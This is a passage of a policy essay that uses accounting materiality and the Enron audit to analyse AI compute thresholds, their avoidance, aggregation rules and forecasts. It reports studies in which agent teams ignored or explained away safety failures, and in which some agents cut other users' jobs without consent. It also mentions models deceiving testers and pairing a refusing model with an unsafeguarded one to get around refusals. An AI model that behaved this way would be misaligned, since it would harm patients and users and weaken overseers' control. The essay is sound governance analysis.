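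Andrews made two other points in Andersen's defence. Auditors usually propose adjustments a month or two after the year ends, and some companies record immaterial ones in the following year. Enron's 1997 accounts already included some corrections left over from 1996, so the net effect on 1997 would be smaller than $51 million. He also said that refusing to make a correction doesn't show an intention to mislead. An auditor who believes an error is intentional or material may not sign the accounts.

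In November 2001 Enron cut its 1997 earnings of $105 million by $96 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron, Dynegy confirm talks; Enron restates earnings*. The Los Angeles Times's *Enron Reissues Financial Reports* reported that the restatement removed $586 million over nearly four years, or about 20 per cent of net income. The passed adjustments show how an auditor could calculate a single-digit percentage for an error equal to half of a year's reported profit, though they were only a small part of the restatement and don't explain Enron's collapse.

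In another part of the restatement, a company aimed exactly at a cut-off. Enron could keep an investment partnership called JEDI, and JEDI's debts, out of its own accounts only if Enron didn't control the other partner. In 1997 a new entity, Chewco, became that partner. The accounting rules required outsiders to have at least 3 per cent of Chewco's capital at risk. SEC staff regarded 3 per cent as a minimum and held that the proper level depended on the circumstances.

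Three per cent of Chewco's $383 million capital was $11.49 million, and the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* alleges that the supposed outside investment was exactly that amount. Most of it came from Barclays bank, and JEDI supplied about $6.6 million in cash to secure the bank's money. Only about $4.9 million, or 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital, could have been at risk. The complaint adds that Chewco wasn't independent either, because an Enron employee ran it. Enron later calculated that including Chewco and JEDI in its accounts added $711 million to its 1997 debt.

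Andrews told the senators that Enron hadn't shown Andersen the agreement about the cash. The rules already required a real investment and a check of who was in control, but the auditors couldn't apply those tests properly to facts they didn't have.

### Ways to stay under a compute threshold

An AI developer can respond to a compute threshold by training a smaller model, or by getting the same capability from compute that the law doesn't count. According to Ansari, Pistillo and Villalobos identify four technical ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and using more inference compute than would normally be efficient. Distillation can have the same effect where the law doesn't count the teacher model's compute. A corporate group might also divide the work among subsidiaries so that none passes the threshold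 alone.

How much these routes help depends on the counting rules. A developer gains little by fine-tuning its own earlier model if the law adds up the compute from both stages. Extra inference is harder to address because it happens after training.

Developers can also lower a total by choosing how to measure it, much as Andersen chose its benchmark. Suppose the design method gives 8 × 10^24 for a model and the machine method gives 1.12 × 10^25. In the EU, the developer can report the lower figure, which is below the threshold, if it honestly believes that figure is accurate to within the permitted margin.

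Burgstahler and Chuk's account of costs and benefits suggests that any bunching below the American threshold should come mainly from developers who would otherwise have finished slightly above it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its compute by about 9 per cent to get below the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods would make up for that loss in under three weeks. A company planning 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by two-thirds, which would take more than seven months to make up.

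Staying below the threshold may also bring little benefit. Many leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and in California a company that has passed 10^26 once could keep its next model smaller and avoid only the duties tied to that model. A developer that has never passed the threshold has more reason to stay below it, and in Illinois that incentive will grow in 2028, when large developers have to start paying for yearly audits.

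### Looking for bunching in AI data

The compute figures in Epoch AI's database of models are mostly outside estimates, which are too rough to test whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. A real cluster just below the EU threshold of 10^25 would be spread across both sides of it.

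There are also few models near the higher threshold, which makes avoidance hard to detect. Suppose a researcher knew the exact training compute of ten models close to 10^26 operations, and that without avoidance each was equally likely to be above or below that threshold. Eight or more would still fall below it by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Studies of company profits can draw on thousands of companies a year, so they can detect much smaller effects.

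The smoothness assumption is also weaker for AI. The largest runs get bigger every year, so the distribution keeps moving. Developers also plan their training around the chips and time they have, which could produce gaps and clusters unrelated to the law.

A better test would copy the comparison around Sarbanes-Oxley. Researchers could check whether a cluster appeared below 10^26 only after the figure became important in law, and whether similar clusters appeared at levels with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25. If clusters were just as common at those levels, the threshold probably didn't cause the one below 10^26.

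Regulators could run this test with better data than the public has, but they would need compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold. In the EU, only providers above 10^25 FLOP have to notify the Commission, but it could use its power to request documents to collect the missing totals. Cloud companies could also supply data. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies, so someone would have to combine their records.

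### Innocent reasons to be below the line

A capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations may fall below the threshold because its training was efficient. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate, but even at this rate, a model that needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need only 7.5 × 10^25 nine months later. Its developer could therefore move from above the threshold to below it without considering the law.

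Developers also have a commercial reason to make models smaller, through distillation or other means, because smaller models cost less to run for millions of customers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company distilled its model to save money or to avoid an audit.

Kaplan's disclosure of Anthropic's low compute totals is weak evidence that the company was avoiding the law. Many of the models were well below 10^26, whereas a company limiting its training runs for that reason would probably stop just below the threshold. This doesn't rule out avoidance, but algorithmic progress is enough to explain the totals.

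Better evidence of deliberate avoidance would come from inside a company. A planning document might show that managers shortened a training run after a lawyer mentioned the threshold. A developer might also have moved part of its training to a subsidiary for no technical reason, or reported a counting method it had never used before. To find such evidence, investigators would usually need a whistleblower or the power to demand documents.

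### Anti-avoidance rules and affiliates

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator disregard the form of an arrangement if its main purpose was to escape the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, transfers it to a sister company, and has that company add another 3 × 10^25. A regulator could use the clause to treat the two stages as one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. With such a clause, legislators don't have to predict every arrangement of this kind.

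The clause would be harder to justify against a company that actually trained a smaller model. Burgstahler and Chuk draw a similar distinction between accounting choices and real changes to the business. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 has used less compute, which is what the law measures, and other developers need to know that they may do the same. If its model is still dangerous, the threshold is in the wrong place or measures the wrong thing, and punishing the developer for its motive wouldn't fix either problem. The clause should therefore apply to arrangements that hide or divide compute, but not to genuine reductions.

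Counting affiliates together deals with the simplest form of splitting without having to ask why a company split the work. California, New York and Illinois already do this for revenue, and a legislature could do the same for compute when affiliates work on the same model. Three subsidiaries that each contributed 4 × 10^25 operations would then total 1.2 × 10^26. Compute for unrelated models should be counted separately, or a company with many small models would seem to have trained a single very large one.

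How well such a rule works depends on how it defines control. If the Texas allegations are right, Enron controlled Chewco through an employee, although Chewco's documents described it as independent. A definition based only on shareholdings would miss such an arrangement. It would also miss two independent companies that agreed to train a model in stages, so the rule would need to cover joint projects.

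### Penalties that depend on intent

Higher penalties for deliberate avoidance seem fair, because an honest developer can easily miscount by 30 per cent. SEC staff likewise treated intent as evidence that a small misstatement was material. But intent is hard to prove, and a penalty that depends on it has to be large enough to make up for the cases where the proof fails.

Suppose a company saves $2 million by concealing that its model is above the threshold, and the state has a one-in-ten chance of proving that it did so deliberately:

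expected penalty = chance of proof × fine

If concealment saves a company $2 million and has a 10% chance of being proved, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000, and the company gains $1.9 million. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make concealment unprofitable. Better access to records would also help, since doubling the chance of proof halves the fine required.

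A developer's intent should affect the size of the penalty but not whether the law covers a model. A model is just as able to help someone make a weapon whether its developer stayed below the threshold deliberately or by accident. If coverage depended on motive, companies would learn not to write down their reasons, and a regulator might spend months reading emails before it could ask for a safety test.

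### A second, qualitative test

With a qualitative test, regulators don't need to establish motive. The EU can designate a model below its threshold whatever the reason for the lower compute, so it can treat a developer that split its training the same way as one that found a better algorithm. This power also reduces the benefit of staying below the threshold. Companies bunch there because they expect to benefit, so a credible power of this kind should discourage some avoidance even if the regulator rarely uses it.

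Designation works only if the regulator has enough information, as the Chewco case shows. A regulator can't designate a model it hasn't heard of, or judge one without access to test results. Developers could file a short notice for models somewhat below the threshold, giving the compute total, the counting method, any earlier model they built on, and the results of a few standard capability tests. For most of these models, the notice would be enough. If one scored as well as models above the threshold, the regulator could ask for a full assessment.

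The accounting record suggests that leaving this decision to the developer is risky. Andersen also had a qualitative standard in 1997. Andrews told the senators that his firm had considered the "total mix" of information, a phrase from the Supreme Court, when it decided to let the $51 million pass.

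## What happens when many small items add up?

A threshold that considers each item alone can miss a large total, even if nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. Accountants have detailed rules for this problem. Andersen let $51 million of adjustments pass at Enron, but it did add them together first. AI laws mostly lack such rules, although small items can build up in at least four ways: a company can modify a model repeatedly, people can use several models together, AI agents can work in teams, and modest incidents can recur.

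### The auditor's list

During an audit, the auditors keep a list of the uncorrected errors they find. They judge each error alone and then all of them together. Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax, and its auditors set overall materiality at $5 million. They find six errors, each of which adds $1 million to profit. No single error is close to the limit, but the total of $6 million exceeds it.

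In a 1999 bulletin, the SEC's staff told companies to add up the errors that affect each subtotal and total in their accounts, and warned against letting errors cancel out. A company that overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $20 million reports the right profit, but investors will think it sells more than it does. If the revenue error is material on its own, the matching expense error doesn't make it immaterial.

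The staff wanted particular care when one of the errors is in an estimate. Suppose a company has overstated its cash by exactly $2 million and has probably been too pessimistic about unpaid bills, by up to $4 million. The errors might cancel out, or profit might be wrong by as much as $2 million in either direction.

Auditors can add up only the errors they find, so they plan their tests around a lower figure than overall materiality. This figure, called *performance materiality*, is commonly 50 to 75 per cent of overall materiality. If overall materiality is $5 million, performance materiality would be between $2.5 million and $3.75 million, which leaves at least $1.25 million for errors the tests miss.

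Auditors also set a much lower level, often about 5 per cent of overall materiality (here, $250,000), and leave errors below it off the list. Twenty errors of that size would total $5 million, so auditors should ignore only errors that would clearly be trivial even in combination. Both percentages are conventions among audit firms, not legal limits, and an auditor may choose lower figures for a risky client.

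### Twenty dollars a year

Errors can also build up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates an expense by $20 every year for five years. Each year it also adds $20 that it doesn't owe to a liability on its balance sheet. Companies had two ways to measure such an error. The *rollover* method counts only the part that arose in the current year, while the *iron curtain* method counts everything now wrong in the balance sheet.

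| Year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

If anything above $50 is material, the error never becomes material under the rollover method, but it does in the third year under the iron curtain method. SEC staff knew of companies that had used the rollover method until the accumulated error was too big to remove without materially distorting profit in the year of the correction. Some of these companies concluded that the false item should stay in the accounts forever.

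The iron curtain method has a weakness too. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, that year's expenses fall by $100, though only $20 of the correction belongs there. The other $80 makes the year look better than it was, but the balance sheet is now right, so under this method there is no error.

The iron curtain method does not always give the larger figure either. In the bulletin's second example, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales in the previous year and $50 of next year's sales in this one. Its balance sheet is wrong by $50, but this year's revenue is too low by $60.

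For financial years ending after 15 November 2006, SEC staff have therefore expected companies to use both methods and to adjust their accounts if either shows a material error. If correcting everything at once would materially distort the current year's accounts, the company makes a "little r" restatement of the earlier years instead.

### Successive changes to one model

The EU's one-third rule for modified models raises the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and another company modifies it three times, using 9 × 10^24 operations each time. Each modification uses 30 per cent of the original compute, so none exceeds the one-third threshold alone. Together they use 90 per cent, and a running total would exceed the threshold early in the second modification.

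The guidelines don't settle whether to add together modifications that reach one-third only in total, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, points out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the test without addressing the point. Orrick notes that the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and counts training compute cumulatively, and advises companies to track their modifications in case the total matters. This is sensible advice, but a company that judged each change separately could cite the guidelines' reference to "the modification" in the singular.

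The rule is clearer for the original developer. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. If the original developer had made the same three changes, its existing duties would have covered them all.

It is also unclear what a later change should be compared with. If a second company modifies the first company's version, the "original model" might be the one that came out of the large pre-training run or the version it actually started from. Under the second reading, the allowance grows with every step. Three companies could each add just under a third of the running total, which would bring it to

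(4/3)^3 ≈ 2.4 times the original compute

and none of them would pass the test.

A small change can also push a model past the main EU threshold and leave it unclear who should respond. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations and a customer adds 2.4 × 10^24. The customer has added only 30 per cent to the original compute, but the total, 1.04 × 10^25, is above the threshold for systemic risk. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible after such a change. But the Act doesn't require the customer to tell the provider about it, so Orrick recommends putting reporting duties and audit rights in the contract. This is harder for a developer that releases its weights openly, because extra contract terms could disqualify it from the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

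The test is stricter when the original model's compute is secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the Commission uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead of one-third of the original compute. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the modifier meets the test after adding about 9 per cent of that amount.

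Adding up compute would still miss some important changes. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by compliance professionals, that a modification can greatly change a model's risks without using much compute. They cite research in which jailbreaking a model by changing its parameters counts as a substantial modification. A fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals might use well under 1 per cent of the original compute, so even fifty such runs could total less than one-third of it.

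The one-third figure is only an indication, so it doesn't bind the Commission. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could apply that test in a way similar to the iron curtain method, by comparing the current model with the last version that anyone assessed. That comparison would need fresh test results, while the rollover method would need only a record of each change. Keeping such a record should take a modifier very little effort, and if a modifier does become a provider, the Commission already limits its documentation duties to the modification itself.

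### Models that people use together

In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that someone can do harm by combining models that are each safe alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that two models together can complete harmful tasks that neither completes reliably alone. For example, a strong model might refuse to write a cyberattack but agree to solve a difficult programming problem that looks innocent. A weaker model without safeguards might then be able to turn the solution into an attack.

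AI laws that count compute do so for one model at a time. The EU adds up the compute of models whose weights a developer merges, but it treats two models that only exchange messages as separate. Adding their compute wouldn't help much anyway, because the combination is dangerous when each model supplies what the other lacks. If a strong model took 10^26 operations and a weak one took 10^23, the total would be 1.001 × 10^26, only 0.1% more than the strong model alone.

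A regulator could test combinations of models directly, but twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It would be more practical to test each new leading model with one or two partners that an attacker would likely choose, such as a good open model with its safeguards removed. These tests would miss some dangerous combinations, but they would catch more than tests of the new model alone.

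### Teams of agents

A team of AI agents can also behave worse than one agent when nobody intends harm and every agent uses the same model. Srinivasan, Jones and colleagues asked AI agents to write a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

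The agents couldn't meet both the safety goal and the cost limit. Twenty-eight of the patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of at least $1,445. Under the cost limit, it could treat only 14. The researchers compared how a single agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders) balanced the two goals.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among 28 patients. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so stronger models didn't always have wider ones. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a developer can't predict a team's behavior from tests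 of a single agent.

They traced much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away any failure they found. Agents are often right to keep to their assigned tasks, because rewriting others' work can cause trouble, but in these teams it often left no agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

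Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any part of the program. An auditor does a somewhat similar job, judging the accounts as a whole after other people have prepared the parts.

The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and its goals could not all be met. A team that treats fewer patients also saves money, as it was asked to. But the single agent faced the same choice and put much more weight on patients' lives.

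Agents may also work for different people who share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. The budget couldn't cover all the jobs, so the agents had to decide which ones mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result on average. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent.

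Larger teams were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models had the opposite problem and stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Better communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients in a full calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time when their members couldn't message each other and 69.5 per cent when they could. In the harder scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent acted on them.

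Paliskara and colleagues could often fix these failures. Stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. But each fix was specific to its setting, so a regulator couldn't assume that one set of instructions would make every team safe.

Missed appointments and unfinished jobs are far less serious than the catastrophes that the American laws cover, so the experiments are weak grounds for putting every team of agents under intensive scrutiny. They better support changing what a developer tests once a law already covers its model. A compute threshold applies in the same way to one agent and a team of nine, and testing a single agent may reveal no problems. If a developer sells its model for use in teams, its safety tests should include teams of agents.

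### Many incidents below the limit

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways that *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) lists: helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without enough human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

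Suppose criminals use a model to attack hospital networks with little human involvement. Over a year it carries out 30 attacks, each of which does $50 million in damage and leads to two deaths. The total is $1.5 billion and 60 deaths, which is above both limits, but no single attack comes close to either. The attacks would qualify if a court treated them as one incident, but the definition has no test for when separate attacks count as one.

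Legislators had a reasonable motive for requiring a single incident. A model with 600 million users would pass 50 serious injuries a year if it contributed to one injury per 10 million users. Without the requirement, the definition would start to work like a threshold based on user numbers and cover almost any very popular model, however unlikely a disaster was.

A narrower rule could combine incidents that involve the same model and the same cause within a year. The 30 hospital attacks would count as one $1.5 billion event, while unrelated accidents among 600 million users would stay separate. Someone would have to decide what "the same cause" means, but that is a smaller task than judging every harm connected with a popular product.

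The rule would also need a list of incidents to add up. Developers in California report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which could keep a running total but couldn't include incidents that developers don't have to report. The reporting threshold would therefore have to be well below the threshold for catastrophe, much as auditors list errors far smaller than overall materiality.

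Companies' own judgments of what is material won't fill this gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks disclosed in the companies' filings for American investors before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk in either filing.

The gap depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Neither the filing before the changes nor the one after covered that type of risk.

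Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harms of this kind fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. The harm then never becomes a financial risk for the company, which has no duty to tell investors about it. The company might lose nothing even if ten million people each lost $50, a total of $500 million.

The method was lenient towards the companies, because one general sentence about a type of risk could count as disclosure. The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks, but 26 per cent of the incidents would still have gone undisclosed even if a warning about any AI harm at all had counted. The databases also record only incidents that somebody noticed, so they probably underrepresent small and scattered harms.

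### Why AI risks don't add up like dollars

An auditor can add up errors because they are all measured in dollars. Compute can also be added up, as a count of operations, but 90 per cent more compute doesn't make a model 90 per cent more dangerous. The extra compute might make hardly any difference, or it might give the model a new ability.

Probabilities are harder to combine, because the total depends on how the risks are connected. Suppose each of ten models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a particular disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes it is

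1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 per cent

If all ten models share one hidden flaw and would fail on the same day, the chance stays at 1 per cent, but the damage could be much greater. If two models can do together what neither can do alone, their combined risk could be above zero even if each model's separate risk is zero. Adding an item can also lower the total. In the experiments with a shared computing budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own to a Claude team improved the result at every team size.

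Many AI risks can't be measured in the same unit. A regulator might receive reports of twelve injuries, a theft of model weights and a model that deceived its testers. It could assign points to each report and add them up, but the total would depend mostly on how many points it gave each kind of event. Keeping a separate list for each kind of harm would avoid this problem, but the regulator could then miss a connection between, say, the theft and a later attack.

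The SEC staff's warning about offsetting errors applies to AI better than the arithmetic of adding up small items does. Making a model much better at refusing requests for cyberattacks doesn't make up for new help it gives with biological weapons, just as an overstated expense doesn't correct overstated revenue. An average safety score could hide the new risk by offsetting it with the improvement.

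A running list of modifications or incidents can still be useful even if they can't be added into a meaningful total. A regulator could require fresh tests once a model's modifications had together used a third as much compute as its original training, or after a set number of similar incidents in a year. The regulator would use the list to decide when to retest, and would rely on the test results to judge whether the danger had grown.

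## How low should the threshold be?

Training compute is only a proxy for danger, so any threshold will put some harmless models through expensive reviews and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous models but adds unnecessary reviews. Whoever sets it must therefore decide how many unnecessary reviews to accept to catch one more dangerous model.

### The price of one more catch

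Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A high threshold might select 20 models for review, 6 of them dangerous, while a low threshold might select 80, 9 of them dangerous.

| Rule | Models reviewed | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models reviewed | Reviews per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20 | 6 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Low threshold | 80 | 9 | 71 | 20 |
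| No threshold (review everything) | 200 | 10 | 190 | 120 |

The low threshold requires 60 more reviews than the high one and catches 3 more dangerous models, which is 20 reviews for each additional catch. The extra reviews are justified if catching a dangerous model is worth more than 20 reviews. Reviewing all 200 models would also catch the last dangerous one, but that would take another 120 reviews.

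To turn this into money, suppose that a review costs $1 million, that a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and that a review halves that chance. Catching one is then worth

0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $50 million

or 50 reviews, so the low threshold pays but reviewing everything doesn't. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1 per cent, a catch is worth $5 million. That still justifies the high threshold, at $3.3 million per catch, but not the low one. Two people can therefore agree about how well compute predicts danger and still want very different thresholds, because they disagree about how likely a disaster is.

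The example also assumes that reviews always recognise dangerous models. If they miss a third of them, finding each additional one at the low threshold takes 30 reviews instead of 20. Better tests would therefore strengthen the case for a low threshold.

### Cheap checks first

The sum changes if the low threshold brings only light duties. Suppose the developers of all 80 models file a short notice with some standard test results, at a twentieth of the cost of a full review. The 20 models above the high threshold get a full review anyway. The regulator uses the notices to pick 10 of the other 60 for a full review, and those 10 include 2 of the 3 dangerous models in that group. The total cost, measured in full reviews, is

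(80 × 0.05) + 20 + 10 = 34

and the scheme catches 8 dangerous models. Compared with the high threshold alone, it costs 14 more reviews and catches 2 more models, or 7 reviews per additional catch. Giving all 80 models a full review would catch one more, for another 46 reviews. If a catch is worth 50 reviews, as in the $50 million case, full reviews for all 80 come out very slightly ahead. At anything below 46, the two-tier scheme is better.

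The result depends on the notices helping the regulator choose which models to review. If its 10 choices were no better than random, it would find only half a dangerous model on average, at 28 reviews per dangerous model found, and would do better to lower the threshold for full reviews. A notice that states only the compute total would help very little, since the regulator already knows that all 60 models fall between the two thresholds.

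In its comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) similarly advised lawmakers to combine compute thresholds with tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions, and suggested capability evaluations as a complement.

### When a precise rule is worth its errors

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a more general version of this choice in *Rules versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court or official to decide later what counts as excessive. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out the right number before any case arises. It usually costs less to apply, because under a standard somebody has to work out what is excessive in each case, and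 people who want to obey may need expensive advice.

Kaplow concluded that the number of similar cases matters a great deal. Suppose a precise AI threshold costs $5 million to research and $10,000 per model to apply, while a general standard costs $500,000 to write and $200,000 per model. The rule becomes cheaper at about 24 models:

($5,000,000 − $500,000) ÷ ($200,000 − $10,000) ≈ 23.7

With 15 models, the standard is cheaper than the rule, at $3.5 million compared with about $5.2 million. With 165 models, the standard costs $33.5 million, while the rule costs less than $7 million.

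If the rule's extra mistakes cost society an average of $50,000 per model, the break-even point rises to about 32 models. If they cost more than $190,000 per model, the rule never breaks even, however many models there are. A precise rule therefore makes the most sense when it covers many models and imposes light duties, because mistakenly including a harmless model then costs little. Individual judgement is easier to afford for the few models that might need very expensive safeguards, and mistakes about those models matter more.

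Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with an idealised standard. A speed limit can include exceptions for weather and traffic, and a court applying a standard may overlook both. Rules and standards can each be simple or detailed, and they differ in whether officials settle the details in advance. A threshold that covers any model above a set amount of compute or a set score on a named test is still a rule, but it should miss fewer dangerous models than one based on compute alone.

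A flexible standard also does little to guide behaviour if people can't predict how officials will apply it. A developer that commits thousands of chips to a training run wants to know beforehand whether it will need an auditor. But rules for AI may go out of date before they save enough money to cover the cost of writing them. In the example, a threshold that needs $5 million of new research every year has to cover at least 27 models a year to be cheaper than a standard that is already written and never needs rewriting.

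### How many models will the thresholds cover?

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each of several compute levels. They first projected the total compute available for AI, using a central growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided that training compute among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 per cent of the training compute.

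The table gives their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models above it at the end of 2028. But the number above 10^26 grows faster, more than tripling in two years, so the higher threshold would keep the number down only for a limited time. In the median forecast, about as many models are above 10^26 at the end of 2028 as are above 10^25 two years earlier.

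The number of new models each year may matter more for a regulator's workload than the running total. The difference between the medians suggests about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and about 34 above 10^26. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so one team working at that pace could complete fewer than five such assessments a year. Examining 48 models that closely would take about ten teams. Officials therefore can't simply extend the most intensive scrutiny to every model above 10^25, though most models wouldn't need anything so thorough.

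Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. This supports the method less than a test on new data would, because they had used data from those years to build the model. The forecasts also don't match what the law will cover. They leave out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it, and they include models that developers may never offer in the EU. The database behind them includes only notable models, such as those highly cited or widely used, so the median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

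Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. By the start of 2030, it forecasts 235, with 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The agreement with Kumar and Manning suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both studies used Epoch AI's database and extrapolated past trends, so they could share the same mistakes.

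Forecasts may overestimate the number of models above 10^26 operations if they assume that developers use most of their extra compute to train larger models for release. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that at least one leading developer did so far less than expected. The true number above 10^26 may therefore be at the lower end of the forecasts, even though the number of very capable models is not.

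### What the actual counts show

The best public count of models above 10^25 FLOP is Epoch AI's list of 33, but its newest entries are from mid-2025, so it isn't a total for December 2026. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint of those forecasts is 34, close to Epoch's count, so their forecast was doing well in mid-2025.

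The list relies on uncertain compute estimates. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 as high-precision and calls 10 speculative. When a developer published too little information, the researchers often estimated compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated Claude Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10^26 but noted that it was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below California's threshold.

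Later reports are harder to trust. *Epoch AI May 2026*, a technology brief from Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the number of models above 10^25 jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. But Epoch AI had already counted 30 in April 2025, as Kumar and Manning noted at the time. The reported jump more likely reflects different ways of counting than a burst of new models.

The number of models above a threshold depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI counts a large training run once, even if the developer later makes several models from it. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that requires a report for every substantially modified version could produce far more reports than there are large training runs.

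### A threshold that follows the largest model

A regulator could keep the workload steadier with a *relative threshold*, which covers models close to the largest one trained so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that model.

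If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold for the next quarter would be 5 × 10^25. If a developer then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the following quarter's threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, the amount used to train the previous largest model.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Widening the range to a factor of about 32 gives 20 to 24 models, and narrowing it to about 3 gives 6 to 8. These figures are uncertain, and the 90 per cent interval for the factor-of-ten rule in 2028 runs from 7 to 35. But the median forecast doesn't keep growing, so a regulator could hire enough staff for that many models.

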